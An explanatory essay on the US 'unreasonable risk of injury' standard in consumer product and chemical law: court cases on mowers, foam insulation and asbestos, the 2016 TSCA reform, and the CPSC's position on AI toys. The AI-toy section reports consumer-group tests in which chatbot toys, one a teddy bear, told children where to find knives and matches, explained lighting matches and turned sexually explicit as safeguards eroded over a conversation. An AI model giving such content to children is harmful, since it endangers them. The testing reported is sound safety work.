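# The "unreasonable risk of injury" standard in US product and chemical law, and its use for AI

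## What "unreasonable risk of injury" means in consumer product law

US federal law uses the "unreasonable risk of injury" standard to limit how dangerous a lawful product may be. Kitchen knives and ladders injure people every year, but few people want them off the market. Other products cause injuries that a cheap guard or a clear label would prevent. Congress chose the word "unreasonable" so that regulators could act against these avoidable dangers and leave products like knives and ladders alone. Legislators have since used the phrase in bills on advanced AI models, and the consumer product regulator has had to take a position on AI toys.

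Two federal statutes use the phrase "unreasonable risk of injury". The *Consumer Product Safety Act* (1972), or CPSA, covers goods that people use at home, at school or in recreation, and the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), an independent agency, enforces it. The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, or TSCA, covers chemicals, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) enforces it. Neither statute defines "unreasonable risk". The legislative history of both points to a balancing test in which the agency weighs the probability and severity of a harm against a restriction's effects on price, usefulness and availability. The EPA's web page *Making a Finding on Unreasonableness of Risk*, which predates the 2016 amendment of TSCA, describes weighing the likelihood and size of the harm against society's loss of the chemical's benefits.

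### The balancing test

The House committee that reported the CPSA in 1972 called a hazard clearly unreasonable if a manufacturer could remove it without making the product less useful, more expensive or harder to get. It said the same of a hazard whose removal would have such effects, if the need to protect the public outweighed them. The committee left other hazards for the CPSC and the courts to judge case by case.

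In *Forester v. CPSC*, a 1977 case about bicycles under an older hazardous-substances law, the federal appeals court in Washington compared the test to the one judges use in tort law. The agency may issue a regulation if the severity of the injury, multiplied by its likelihood, offsets the harm that the regulation does to manufacturers and consumers. The Fifth Circuit, another federal appeals court, applied that wording to the CPSA in *Aqua Slide 'N' Dive v. CPSC* (1978) and added that the rule must be a workable way of reducing the risk.

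Suppose an injury has probability *p* and severity *S*, and a rule would prevent a share *e* of the harm but put a burden *B* on makers and users. The rule is justified when *e × p × S* is at least *B*. Judges do not require an exact figure for each term, and the Fifth Circuit accepted that the CPSC need not run an elaborate cost-benefit analysis. The CPSC must still consider every term and produce evidence that together they support the rule.

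Whether a risk is unreasonable depends on the burden of the remedy as well as the danger. A 1972 Senate report gave the example of a sharp knife, which may pose a reasonable risk because a blunt one is safe but useless. The same blade in a child's cutlery set may pose an unreasonable risk. Under this test, a risk can also become unreasonable without growing, if someone invents a cheap way to remove it.

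*Aqua Slide* shows that a court may treat a remote risk as unreasonable when the injury is severe. The case concerned the CPSC's first safety standard, which covered swimming pool slides. Adults who went down head first could strike the bottom of the pool and be left paralysed. More than 350,000 slides were in use, and the CPSC could find no more than 11 such cases in six years. The industry put the risk at about one in 10 million for slide users, lower than an average person's risk of being killed by lightning. The Fifth Circuit nevertheless thought that the risk could be unreasonable if a standard could really be expected to reduce it without making slides scarce or spoiling their use. It struck down the requirements for warning signs and a ladder chain because the CPSC had only an untested theory that the signs would work, had too little evidence for the chain, and had not properly studied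 the effect on buyers. In the formula's terms, the CPSC had shown *p* and *S* but had too little evidence on *e* and *B*.

Consumers' knowledge of the risk also matters. The court said that if buyers understand how severe and how likely an injury is and still want the product, their judgment may well be reasonable.

### What the CPSC must find before it makes a rule

The CPSA does not define "unreasonable", but it defines "risk of injury" as a risk of death, personal injury, or serious or frequent illness. The definition does not mention lost money or lost privacy. The risk must also come from a "consumer product", meaning an article or a component of one. Congress excluded several categories from that term, including motor vehicles, aircraft, medicines, food, pesticides and tobacco.

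The CPSC can respond to an unreasonable risk with a safety standard or a ban. A standard under section 7 consists of performance requirements, which set a result and leave the design to the manufacturer, or requirements for warnings or instructions. Each requirement must be "reasonably necessary" to prevent or reduce an unreasonable risk. To ban a product under section 8, the CPSC must also find that no feasible standard would adequately protect the public.

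Until 1981 the central findings were that a rule was reasonably necessary and in the public interest. Merrill (1981), in *CPSC Regulation of Cancer Risks in Consumer Products*, noted that Congress had just passed amendments with important changes of substance and procedure. Under the Act as it now stands, the CPSC may not issue a rule unless it finds that:

a. the rule is reasonably necessary to eliminate or reduce an unreasonable risk of injury, and is in the public interest;

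b. where the industry has already adopted a voluntary standard, that standard is unlikely to reduce the risk adequately, or too few firms are likely to comply with it;

c. the expected benefits bear a reasonable relationship to the costs; and

d. the rule imposes the least burdensome requirement that prevents or adequately reduces the risk.

The last of these requires the CPSC to consider lighter measures and explain why they would not be enough. Under the preference for voluntary standards, if an industry group answers the CPSC's first notice with a plan for its own standard, and the finished standard looks likely to reduce the risk adequately and win substantial compliance, the CPSC must end its rulemaking and rely on that standard. The CPSC must also publish an analysis of costs and benefits, including those it cannot express in money, and describe the alternatives it rejected.

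Any consumer, or anyone a rule adversely affects, may ask a federal appeals court to review the rule. The court may affirm it only if "substantial evidence" in the whole record supports the CPSC's findings. Substantial evidence is evidence that a reasonable mind might accept as adequate to support a conclusion, after considering the contrary evidence. Congress chose this test over the looser "arbitrary and capricious" test because it wanted judges to examine the CPSC's work more closely. For mandatory toy standards and standards for durable infant products, a later subsection substitutes the general rules of administrative review and omits the sentence on substantial evidence.

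The CPSC has quicker tools for products already on sale. It can ask a district court to order the seizure or recall of a product that presents an "imminent and unreasonable risk" of death, serious illness or severe injury. It can also order a recall itself, after offering a hearing, if a product has a defect that creates a "substantial product hazard". Congress does not require the CPSC to compare the costs and benefits of either action.

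### The duty of firms to report

Section 15(b) instead uses the same phrase to define a reporting duty. Manufacturers, distributors and retailers must inform the CPSC immediately when they obtain information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a product creates an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death. They must also report products that break a safety rule and defects that could create a substantial hazard.

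In interpreting this duty, the CPSC (2019) asks firms to do the balancing themselves. They should consider how useful the product or the feature causing the risk is, how exposed consumers are to the risk, and how severe and likely the injury would be. They should also consider the state of the art, whether alternative designs exist, and whether eliminating the risk is feasible. The CPSC interprets "serious injury" broadly and presumes an injury is serious if it keeps someone away from school or work for more than a day.

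A firm needs far less proof to report than the CPSC needs to regulate. The CPSC expects a report whenever a reasonable person could conclude that the risk is unreasonable, even if no final determination is possible yet. Firms should not wait for a serious injury. Test results, expert reports and customer complaints can be enough. A firm may also deny in its report that the product is dangerous. The lower threshold makes sense because a report only starts an inquiry and does not take the product off the market.

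### Lawn mowers: a rule built on counted injuries

In the late 1970s the blades of walk-behind power mowers injured about 77,000 people a year in the United States, an estimated 9,900 of whom lost at least one finger or toe. In 1979 the CPSC issued a standard with three main parts: a test in which a foot-shaped probe must not touch the blade, a control that stops the blade within three seconds after the operator lets go, and a warning label. The CPSC aimed to prevent some 60,000 injuries a year, according to its press release, *Vote For Safety Standard for Walk Behind Power Lawn Mowers*.

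The manufacturers' trade association challenged nearly all of the standard. A consumer, John Hayward, also challenged it, arguing that three seconds was too slow. The Fifth Circuit upheld almost the whole standard in *Southland Mower Company v. Consumer Product Safety Commission* (1980), relying heavily on the arithmetic of costs and benefits.

| Item | CPSC estimate |
|---|---|
| Cost of blade injuries per year, without pain and suffering | $253 million |
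| Mowers in use | about 40 million |
| Injury cost per mower per year | $6.35 |
| Saving per mower per year, if the standard prevents 83% of that cost | $5.30 |
| Added price per mower | $35 |
| Added price per year over an eight-year life | $4.40 |
| Net benefit per mower per year | $0.90 |

The manufacturers replied that owners replace only an eighth of all mowers each year, so the first-year saving would average 70 cents per mower against a cost of $4.40. The Fifth Circuit rejected the comparison. Only people who buy the new mowers pay the $4.40, and they get the full $5.30 saving. The margin was still thin, because on these figures the standard's benefits would have equalled its costs at 69% effectiveness. But the CPSC had put no money value on pain and suffering, and including any would widen the margin.

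The manufacturers also argued that owners who took off a safety shield had chosen the risk. The judges answered that Congress meant foreseeable misuse to count, and that nothing showed owners understood how likely a blade injury was.

The judges rejected one part of the standard for lack of data. The CPSC wanted the foot probe applied at the discharge chute, where the cut grass comes out, as well as at the rear. It relied on a non-random sample of 36 foot injuries, only one of which had happened at the chute while the operator held the handle. The judges would not infer an injury rate from a single case. They reasoned that losing a toe is serious, but not so serious that almost any chance of it would be unreasonable, so the CPSC had to show that the injury was significantly likely.

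Yet the court upheld a strength test for the shields even though almost no injury data supported it. The CPSC had already proved that blades injure feet at the rear of the mower and that shields prevent these injuries, and a broken shield would not protect users. The CPSC therefore needed data to prove that the danger existed, but could rely on common sense for some details of the remedy.

### Foam insulation: a ban built on a model

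Urea-formaldehyde foam is a home insulation that installers mix on site and pump into the walls, where it hardens. It gives off formaldehyde gas. After a six-year investigation, the CPSC found that the foam posed an unreasonable risk of both irritation and cancer, and in April 1982 it banned the foam from homes and schools. The agency conceded that the ban could not stand without both findings. The Fifth Circuit rejected both findings in *Gulf South Insulation v. United States Consumer Product Safety Commission* (1983).

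The cancer finding began with a study in which an industry institute exposed 240 rats to formaldehyde at an average of 14.3 parts per million, six hours a day, five days a week. After 24 months, 103 had nasal cancers. For household exposure, the CPSC used measurements it had set out to gather as the first step of its investigation, before it knew of the rat study. Formaldehyde levels averaged 0.08 parts per million in 1,164 homes over the nine years after the foam was installed, compared with 0.03 in 103 homes without it. The agency used the rat results and home measurements in a computer model called Global 79 to estimate the added cancer risk for someone who lived in an insulated home for nine years, 16 hours a day, at between 0 and 51 in a million.

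The court found fault with both the home measurements and the rat experiment. Of the 1,164 homes, 827 belonged to people who had complained about the insulation, and the CPSC never explained why it had not measured a random sample. The data therefore came largely from unusual homes, although the model was meant to describe the average one. The judges also thought it bad science to draw a precise estimate from a single rat experiment of that size, and observed that 20 more or fewer cancers would have changed the prediction drastically. Some of the rats had also breathed far more than the average dose, up to a near-lethal 32.4 parts per million.

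The example of the 20 rats is the weaker part of this reasoning. By a standard sampling calculation, a swing of that size is about two and a half standard errors, so chance alone would seldom produce it. Estimating household risk from the rats' dose required a larger inference. The rats breathed roughly 180 times the average level in the insulated homes, and groups exposed to 5.6 and 2.0 parts per million had shown no statistically significant number of cancers. The model assumed that formaldehyde has no safe threshold and that risk falls linearly with dose. The Fifth Circuit called that probably the most controversial assumption in the model, but did not rule on it.

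The industry's own evidence was 11 studies covering 10,000 workers, none of which found a significant excess of cancer. The judges did not accept that these studies showed the product was safe, because a sample that small was unlikely to reveal a risk of about one in 20,000.

The irritation finding had stronger evidence behind it, but the court still rejected it. The CPSC had investigated 350 homes where people reported burning eyes, coughs, headaches and nausea. The judges agreed that these complaints showed a real problem, but the complaints could not show how often such symptoms occurred. For that, the CPSC cited a National Academy of Sciences committee, which thought that somewhat less than 20% of healthy adults might react at 0.25 parts per million. The court gave this estimate no weight because the committee had not said how severe the reaction would be and had considered a level well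 above that of most insulated homes. In the court's view, the CPSC could not call a risk unreasonable without predicting, "at least in general terms", how likely the injury was.

The CPSC petitioned for a rehearing and accused the court of several significant errors of fact and law.

### Proof and casualties

The CPSC's injury counts were enough to support the mower rule, but its foam risk estimate, modelled from sparse data, was not enough to support a ban. The size of the risk does not explain the difference. At its upper end, the cancer estimate was roughly 500 times the one-in-10-million figure for pool slides, which the same court had been willing to treat as potentially unreasonable, although the two figures measure exposure differently. In the foam case, the CPSC lacked a credible value for *p* at the levels people actually breathed.

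Critics object that such a test rewards waiting for casualties. The Senate report on a 1969 product safety law called it "primitive to wait until a number of people have lost their lives", at least where injury is clearly going to occur, and the Fifth Circuit quoted the line with approval when it upheld the shield test. The objection is strongest for slow or rare harms. A hospital records a severed toe and its cause the same day, but a cancer may appear decades later with nothing to link it to the foam in a wall. The judges in the foam case conceded that a study of 10,000 workers would probably miss the effect. For such harms, the evidence that courts accept most easily may not exist until a great many people have been exposed.

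Rules took a long time even when injuries were well documented. The mower manufacturers first petitioned for a standard in August 1973, and the CPSC's standard took effect at the end of 1981. At 77,000 injuries a year, mowers hurt more than 600,000 people in that time. Much of the delay came from drafting, public comment and the time allowed for redesign, so the standard of proof does not account for all of it.

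Defenders answer that the burden of proof stops agencies from banning useful products on a guess. In a 1978 case about matchbooks, the federal appeals court in Boston wrote that "unreasonable risk of injury" presupposes "a real, and not a speculative, risk", and that the CPSC must demonstrate that risk before regulating. The Fifth Circuit adopted this wording. According to the industry, the foam was cheap, fire-resistant and suitable for existing houses. The record also tended to show that most of the illness it did cause came from faulty installation, and a product standard might have addressed that problem at much less cost than a ban.

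The defenders of *Gulf South* have the stronger argument on the foam case, because the CPSC could have obtained the missing evidence by measuring levels in randomly chosen homes and estimating irritation at those levels. The decision does not forbid modelling, and the judges left several of the disputed assumptions undecided. Their reasoning is much less helpful to an agency facing a new hazard for which no representative sample exists.

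Some critics think the CPSC already has too much freedom. In a 2025 comment to the agency, the Pacific Legal Foundation, a law firm that litigates against it, argued that without clear definitions of "unreasonable" and "defect" the CPSC can decide for itself what level of risk is acceptable. Its main example is that the CPSC treats cribs as safe for sleep, even though misuse accounted for 82% of crib-related deaths from 2002 to 2021, but pursues other infant products over the same pattern of misuse. The complaint concerns recalls, where the CPSC must find a defect and a substantial hazard but can skip the cost comparison. It is much weaker against safety standards and bans, where the CPSC has to make the full set of findings and defend them in court.

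## The asbestos ban and the chemical law that was rewritten after it

The EPA had to meet a similar test when it tried to ban asbestos under TSCA. It lost, although scientists knew far more about asbestos than about formaldehyde foam. Partly in response, Congress rewrote the statute in 2016, and "unreasonable risk" no longer means the same thing in consumer product law and chemical law.

### Section 6 as enacted in 1976

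TSCA separated chemicals already on the market from new ones. Tens of thousands of existing chemicals stayed on sale without any required safety testing (Rothschild, 2023, *Unreasonable Risk*). Section 6 let the EPA restrict an existing chemical if it found a reasonable basis to conclude that the chemical "presents or will present" an unreasonable risk of injury to health or the environment, at any stage from manufacture to disposal.

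The EPA then had to protect people adequately "using the least burdensome requirements". The statute listed seven kinds of restriction, in order: a ban or cap on all production, bans or caps for particular uses, warning labels, record-keeping and testing, controls on commercial use, controls on disposal, and a duty to notify customers and replace or buy back the chemical. Before choosing, the EPA had to consider the chemical's benefits, the availability of substitutes and the economic consequences of the rule. The test for whether it could regulate was thus the same balancing test as in consumer product law, and the EPA likewise needed substantial evidence for its rules to survive review in court.

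### The 1989 ban

The EPA made asbestos its test case and announced plans to regulate it in 1979. Asbestos is a fire-resistant mineral fibre, and breathing its dust can cause lung cancer, scarring of the lungs, or mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining around the lungs. The agency's expert panel reviewed more than 100 studies, and the EPA concluded that asbestos could cause cancer at any level of exposure, whatever the type or size of the fibre.

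The final rule of July 1989 banned almost all asbestos products in three stages:

a. from August 1990, flooring, roofing felt, clothing and any new use;

b. from August 1993, most brakes and other friction products;

c. from August 1996, the remaining friction products, along with pipe, shingles and coatings.

The EPA expected the rule to save 202 lives, or 148 after discounting, at a cost of $450 million to $800 million, depending on the price of substitutes. That is about $2 million to $5 million per life.

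### The court's arithmetic

Manufacturers sued, and in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991) the Fifth Circuit struck down most of the ban. The judges accepted that asbestos was dangerous and left the EPA free to treat all types of fibre alike, but they objected to how the agency had weighed the ban against its costs and against milder measures.

The cost per life saved varied widely between products. Brakes and other friction products accounted for more than 102 of the discounted lives saved, at a comparatively low cost. By the EPA's own estimates, banning other products would cost much more per life saved.

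| Product | Lives saved over 13 years | Cost of ban | Cost per life saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipe | 3 | $128–227 million | $43–76 million |
| Shingles | 0.32 | $23–34 million | $72–106 million |
| Coatings | 3.33 | $46–181 million | $14–54 million |
| Paper products | 0.60 | $4–5 million | $7–8 million |
| Gaskets | 32 | $207–263 million | $6–8 million |

Cities used asbestos pipe for water mains and sewage. The EPA estimated that banning it would save three lives by the year 2000, when its count stopped. The ban would cost $128 million if substitutes were cheap, or about $43 million per life saved, and $227 million if they were expensive, or about $76 million per life. The EPA admitted that this was a high price, but answered that the ban would go on saving lives after 2000, which it listed as "unquantified benefits".

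To bring even the lower estimate down to $8 million per life, the top of the range for gaskets, the uncounted lives would have had to raise the number saved by the pipe ban from three to 16. The court held that unquantified benefits could decide a close case but could not make up a gap this large, especially because the EPA had left them uncounted by choosing such a short period.

Discounting raised the cost per life saved. Economists give a future cost or benefit less weight than a present one, and at the EPA's rate of 3% a life saved *t* years from now counts as 1/1.03^*t* of a life saved today. The judges noted that some commentators reject discounting for human lives, but thought that discounting only the costs would skew the comparison. They also faulted the EPA for discounting from the year of exposure when the injury might come much later. If the disease appears 30 years after exposure,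 discounting from the injury shrinks the benefit by a further factor of 2.4 and raises the lower figure for pipe from $43 million per life to about $104 million.

The EPA had also declined to estimate the harm that substitutes might do. The most likely replacements for asbestos pipe were ductile iron and PVC, whose manufacture involves the carcinogen vinyl chloride. The agency conceded that making either might cause about as much cancer as making asbestos pipe. For brakes, a study the EPA had commissioned left open whether substitutes would be safe, and one of its authors predicted that extra road deaths would outweigh the health gains. The court held that once a challenger produced credible evidence that a substitute was dangerous, the EPA had to weigh that danger, though it did not have to test every substitute.

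In a footnote, the judges noted that swallowed toothpicks would kill more than a dozen Americans over the same 13 years, about twice as many people as the bans on pipe, shingles and roof coatings would save. Their point about the substitutes is much stronger than this comparison, which is poor because it relies on a count of lives saved that they had just criticised for stopping too soon.

### The least burdensome requirement

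The rule would have failed even with better figures, because the EPA had not worked out how many lives warning labels or stricter workplace controls would save, or at what cost. It had compared no further regulation under TSCA with an end to asbestos manufacture, and the five versions of the ban it considered differed only in their dates.

The Fifth Circuit read the statute as ranking its restrictions from the least burdensome to a total ban. The EPA had to start with the least burdensome, estimate its costs and benefits, and show that it would leave too much risk before considering the next. The agency had thought these estimates pointless because it believed that no level of exposure was free of risk, but the court answered that Congress had not asked for zero risk.

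The ban on asbestos brakes shows how demanding this requirement was. The court called the EPA's work on brakes the agency's most impressive and said it would have been tempted to uphold the ban if the dispute had been only about the numbers. A ban for new vehicles seemed reasonable, because manufacturers were already fitting most of them with asbestos-free brakes. The court still struck it down with the rest of the ban, because the EPA had not shown that lesser controls would fail.

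The practical difficulty for an agency was the amount of analysis. To ban one product, it had to estimate the remaining risk and the cost under several measures it did not want to use, and asbestos went into dozens of products. The CPSC still has its own least burdensome requirement.

The surviving parts of the 1989 rule let the EPA keep banning new uses of asbestos and products that nobody was making or importing when it issued the rule. But the EPA never reissued the wider ban, and it did not try again to ban an existing chemical under the 1976 version of section 6.

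Many EPA staff and environmental groups concluded that if the asbestos ban had failed the cost test, no ban could pass it. Rothschild disputes this, drawing on the agency's archives. In her account, the EPA lost years to a quarrel with the White House budget office over whether the workplace safety agency should deal with asbestos instead. She argues that the EPA then refused to count many of the benefits and value them in money, although it had the information to do so and could have justified the ban. The court's opinion gives her some support, since the judges came close to accepting the ban on brakes for new vehicles. But a fuller count of benefits would not have filled the gap in the EPA's analysis of less burdensome alternatives, so the requirement to choose the least burdensome option was also an obstacle.

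### What Congress changed in 2016

By the 2010s states had passed more than 1,100 laws on chemical hazards, and manufacturers wanted uniform federal rules. Democrats in Congress wanted regulators to decide whether a chemical's risk was unreasonable without considering costs. They got this change in the Frank R. Lautenberg Chemical Safety for the 21st Century Act, and in return accepted wider federal power to override state restrictions.

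The amended law still does not define "unreasonable risk". But it bars the EPA from considering "costs or other nonrisk factors" when it decides whether a risk is unreasonable, as Yen and Bowers (2021) explain in *Title I of the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA)*, a summary for Congress. The EPA considers economic consequences only afterwards, when it chooses the restriction.

| | 1976 law | Since 2016 |
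|---|---|---|
| Trigger for restricting an existing chemical | Unreasonable risk, taking costs and benefits into account | Unreasonable risk, leaving out costs and other non-risk factors |
| Strength of the restriction | Adequate protection by the least burdensome means | Enough that the chemical no longer presents the unreasonable risk |
| Reviewing existing chemicals | At the EPA's discretion | The EPA must choose priorities, evaluate them and regulate any unreasonable risk |
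| New chemicals | A firm could go ahead if the EPA did not act in time | A firm must wait for a finding |
| Standard of proof in court | Substantial evidence | Substantial evidence |

The description "weighs risks against costs" therefore no longer fits TSCA's trigger. The finding of unreasonable risk now excludes the burden, which is *B* in the formula for consumer products. It also excludes the product's usefulness, so it could not take into account the argument that a sharp knife poses a reasonable risk because a blunt one is useless.

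Suppose a solvent causes cancer in some workers who use it, and the only substitute is very expensive. Under the 1976 law, the EPA could have called the risk reasonable because of that expense. Now it must judge the risk to health first, including the risk to groups who are more exposed or more susceptible than the general population. If it finds the risk unreasonable, it can consider the substitute's price when choosing between a ban, a slow phase-out or better ventilation. The measure it chooses must remove the unreasonable risk whatever the price, although the EPA may grant a time-limited exemption for a critical use that has no feasible safer alternative.

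Congress also deleted the "least burdensome" requirement, so the EPA no longer has to prove that every milder measure would fail. It must still consider the costs and benefits of its rule and of at least one alternative.

### New chemicals: permission before manufacture

Section 5 covers chemicals that are not yet on the market, and is the part of TSCA most similar to the AI bills that would let the government block a model. A company must notify the EPA at least 90 days before it starts to make a new chemical. Under the 1976 law, the company could begin if the EPA did nothing before the review period ended, so an overworked agency could let a chemical through without judging it safe.

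Since 2016 the EPA has had to make a finding on every new chemical, again without considering costs, and the wording determines what happens next:

a. If the chemical *presents* an unreasonable risk, the EPA must restrict or prohibit it to the extent necessary to protect against that risk.

b. If the EPA lacks enough information for a reasoned evaluation, or if without that information the chemical *may present* an unreasonable risk, it must issue an order that limits or forbids manufacture, often until the company supplies test results. Large-scale production with substantial exposure also leads to an order.

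c. If the chemical is *not likely to present* an unreasonable risk, the company may go ahead.

The new default shifts the consequences of missing evidence to the company that wants to sell a new chemical. The EPA must gather evidence that an existing chemical poses an unreasonable risk while sales continue, but missing evidence is itself a reason to restrict a new one. If the EPA misses its deadline for reviewing a new chemical, the company has to keep waiting.

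The statute doesn't set a probability for "not likely", and how much certainty the phrase demands is still disputed. On a lenient reading, a chemical passes if an unreasonable risk is less probable than not. On a strict reading, the EPA must be confident that no such risk will arise. If the agency put the chance of an unreasonable risk at 30%, it would have to approve the chemical under the lenient reading but could not under the strict one. In August 2026, two environmental groups asked the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, to review the EPA's approval of two chemicals for making semiconductors (Bergeson, 2026, *NGOs Challenge EPA Approval of Two New Chemicals*). The court could use the case to say how sure the agency must be.

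### The rules of 2024 in court

The EPA returned to asbestos in March 2024, using its amended powers to ban the remaining uses of chrysotile, the type still in industrial use in the United States, mainly in equipment for making chlorine. In July 2025 the Fifth Circuit paused the litigation over the rule for six months while the agency reconsidered it, as the National Law Review reported in *EPA's 2024 Asbestos Ban Paused as Fifth Circuit Grants Abeyance* (2025). The case later resumed. Olin, one of the few companies still using chrysotile, withdrew its challenge shortly before the hearing in June 2026 and asked the EPA for two more years to comply, according to Bloomberg Law's *Olin Drops Lawsuit Opposing EPA's Chrysotile Asbestos Rule*.

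Among the remaining challengers, chemical industry associations argued that the ban went too far, while the steelworkers' union wanted interim protection for more workers and health groups wanted the EPA to cover other types and uses of asbestos. On November 19, 2026, the Fifth Circuit dismissed every petition in *Texas Chemistry Council v. EPA* because no challenger had properly shown standing, meaning a concrete injury that the court could remedy. The industry associations' opening brief had addressed standing in two sentences.

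The 2024 rule therefore stands as written. *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands* (Gelman, 2026) notes that the rule is the first asbestos ban under TSCA to survive an appeal, though it does not cover asbestos already in old buildings. The judges did not decide whether the EPA had proved its case, so the ruling offers little guidance for the next ban.

Two months earlier, on September 15, 2026, the same court had struck down the EPA's 2024 rule on methylene chloride, a solvent found in paint strippers, in *East Fork Enterprises v. EPA*. The rule had prohibited 40 of 53 uses and allowed the other 13 under strict controls, according to *Methylene Chloride Ruling Limits EPA Rule* (Jones, 2026). *Appellate Court Grants Industry Petitioners' Petition for Review* (Bergeson, 2026) reports that the court also threw out the risk finding on which the rule was based, citing errors of law and a lack of substantial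 evidence.

The judges sharply criticized the EPA's science and held that the agency had not used the best available science, which TSCA requires. Bergeson (2026) concludes in *The East Fork Decision* that the agency cannot play down evidence in its record without a robust justification. The EPA failed on the risk finding itself, even though Congress had already removed costs from that finding. This fits Rothschild's argument that the 2016 bargain did not address the underlying problem of evidence.

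Courts can also apply the substantial evidence test to an agency's decision to leave something unregulated. The Ninth Circuit sent back the EPA's rule on decaBDE, a flame retardant, because the agency lacked substantial evidence for leaving some routes of exposure unregulated (Duvall, Carra and Morrow, *TSCA Mid-Year Update*, 2026).

The EPA is changing how it evaluates existing chemicals. Under the Biden administration, it adopted a "whole chemical" approach, in which it makes one finding for a substance across all its uses. The Trump administration has proposed dropping this approach and letting the EPA leave particular uses out of an evaluation, along with exposures unlikely to result in unreasonable risk. The agency planned to publish the final rule in April 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *Toxic Substances Control Act in Transition* (2026). A group of states defended the whole-chemical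 approach in an August 2026 brief in a case about another solvent, trichloroethylene (California Attorney General, 2026).

### Delay and unpredictability

Manufacturers complain that the present law is slow and hard to plan for. A company with a new chemical cannot start production until the EPA makes its finding, even if the finding is late, and a competitor abroad may not have to wait. The company also cannot look up how much risk counts as unreasonable.

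For existing chemicals, the case of methylene chloride supports the complaint about unpredictability. In 2020 the EPA found an unreasonable risk to health in 47 of the 53 uses and cleared the other six. In 2024 it issued a rule that banned or restricted all 53, and in 2026 a court cancelled that rule. A factory owner who invested in compliance in 2024 did so for a rule that no longer exists. But litigation, some of it brought by industry, and changes of administration caused much of this instability, and restoring the cost test would not remove either.

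Defenders of the 2016 law answer that the old system was quick for manufacturers because nobody checked the chemicals and the public bore the risk. Hitchcock (2026), in *Court's methylene chloride decision leaves public health in danger*, similarly objects that the *East Fork* ruling leaves workers and consumers exposed to methylene chloride, which is linked to cancer and death. According to the Asbestos Disease Awareness Organization (2026), one of the challengers in the asbestos case, the government's lawyer argued at the June 2026 hearing that if the EPA could not ban asbestos, it was unclear when it could ever ban a chemical.

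The asbestos record supports the defenders on existing chemicals. The EPA began work on a ban in 1979 but did not ban the remaining uses of chrysotile until 2024. Rothschild cites recent estimates of more than 40,000 US deaths from asbestos a year. Many of those people breathed the dust decades ago, so the 1989 rule could have prevented only some of the deaths. The case for making new chemicals wait is less clear, because a delay can also keep a safer substitute off the market while the more dangerous chemical stays on sale.

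## AI toys before the Consumer Product Safety Commission

In May 2021, CPSC staff proposed a way to check consumer products that contain AI for hazards. Their report, *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning In Consumer Products* (2021), set out four steps:

a. find out whether a product has AI components;

b. assess what the AI does in the product;

c. analyze how people can be expected to interact with it, and what could follow;

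d. check whether the product changes as its software learns, and whether it stays safe.

The last step deals with software updates, which let a company change a toy after it leaves the factory, as it could not change a mower blade. Speakers at a staff forum in March 2021 warned that such changes make a product hard to evaluate after an accident. The staff had made the most progress on the first step. Students and professors at Worcester Polytechnic Institute, working with the staff, had listed four components (data sources, algorithms, computations and connections) and counted a product as AI-capable if it had all four.

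The report carries a notice that the Commission had not reviewed or accepted it, and the staff planned to ask the commissioners to approve particular projects in later annual plans. The framework was a method for finding hazards and included no test for deciding when a risk is unreasonable. The staff wrote that no statute authorized the CPSC to regulate AI applications specifically, but that its existing authority covered consumer products with AI built into them.

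### The toy tests and the CPSC's response

Toys with built-in chatbots soon gave the agency a practical case. In 2025 the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, tested several of them. A teddy bear called Kumma told the testers where to find knives and matches, explained step by step how to light a match, and drifted into sexually explicit talk. Hinduja (2026) recounts in *Banning AI Toys for Four Years Won't Make Kids Safer* that the bear's safeguards held at first but broke down as the conversation went on. The maker, FoloToy, temporarily withdrew the bear and ran a safety audit.

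When PIRG tested toys again in 2026, it found that FoloToy had fixed its weak safeguards and that a talking rocket from another company, Curio, had strong ones, according to *Five biggest toys banned for children in New York* (Giella, 2026). But a third toy, the Ily Yeti, still produced dangerous and mature content. The tests show that such conversations can happen, but not how often a child would start one or act on the answer.

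Three Democratic senators, Amy Klobuchar, Maria Cantwell and Edward Markey, wrote to the CPSC about AI toys on January 15, 2026. That date comes from Markey's press release, *Markey, Klobuchar, Cantwell Raise Concerns on the Use of AI in Toys* (2026); the Senate Commerce Committee's copy of the letter (2025) has the wrong year. The senators cited the matches and knives, and also warned that AI toys could inhibit creativity, disturb children's understanding of relationships and collect sensitive information. They asked what the agency had done to make AI toys safe, how many were in circulation, what independent testing they went through, and whether the CPSC needed more authority from Congress.

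Acting Chairman Peter Feldman replied on February 13. A law-firm article, *Maryland's AI Toy Safety Act* (2026), describes the reply and concludes that the CPSC was not taking steps to apply its powers to AI in toys. On February 16, Feldman explained his position to the industry at Toy Fair, a trade show in New York. The CPSC published the speech as *Acting Chairman Peter A. Feldman of the U.S. Consumer Product Safety Commission* (2026).

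Feldman said that the CPSC protects Americans from unreasonable risk of injury and that this "has always meant physical injury". In his view, the agency has no authority over mental, emotional or psychological harm, or over physical harm "not proximately caused by a product's physical characteristics or operation". A proximate cause is one close enough to the harm for the law to attach responsibility to it. He added that the agency's injury and incident data so far contained no evidence that AI in toys had injured children.

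He said the CPSC could act if an AI toy presented an unreasonable risk of physical injury, and he reminded manufacturers of their duty to report. He looked to the industry's own standards committee for new safety requirements.

The speech is not a rule, and Feldman was the only sitting commissioner when he gave it. A later Commission could take a different view. If a manufacturer then sued, the judges would interpret the statute for themselves, because in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) the Supreme Court ended judicial deference to agencies' readings of unclear laws.

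### Whether "injury" includes psychological harm

The CPSA's definition of "risk of injury" includes "personal injury" and "illness" without the word "physical", so it may cover psychological harm. A section added to the Act in 1990 requires manufacturers to report certain lawsuits over "grievous bodily injury" and lists examples such as amputation and severe burns. If "personal injury" already meant bodily injury, Congress had little reason to use "bodily" in the later section. The word "illness" supports the broader reading even more, since doctors and ordinary speakers both call severe depression an illness.

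History supports Feldman's narrower reading. Congress passed the Act out of concern about burns, poisonings and severed fingers, and the CPSC has worked on hazards of that kind for half a century. Its guidance on serious injuries gives examples such as fractures, concussions and cuts that need stitches. The wider reading may also be hard to limit. If distress counts as injury, the agency might have to decide whether a frightening board game or a doll with an unrealistic figure is safe, which few people in 1972 would have expected.

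The text allows a position between these two. A diagnosable disorder caused by a toy is an "illness" in the ordinary sense of the word, and would qualify if it were serious or frequent. Loneliness, excessive attachment to a talking bear, or exposure to sexual language would qualify only if it led to such a disorder. Feldman's exclusion of all psychological harm therefore seems too broad, though a court might well accept it because of the agency's long practice.

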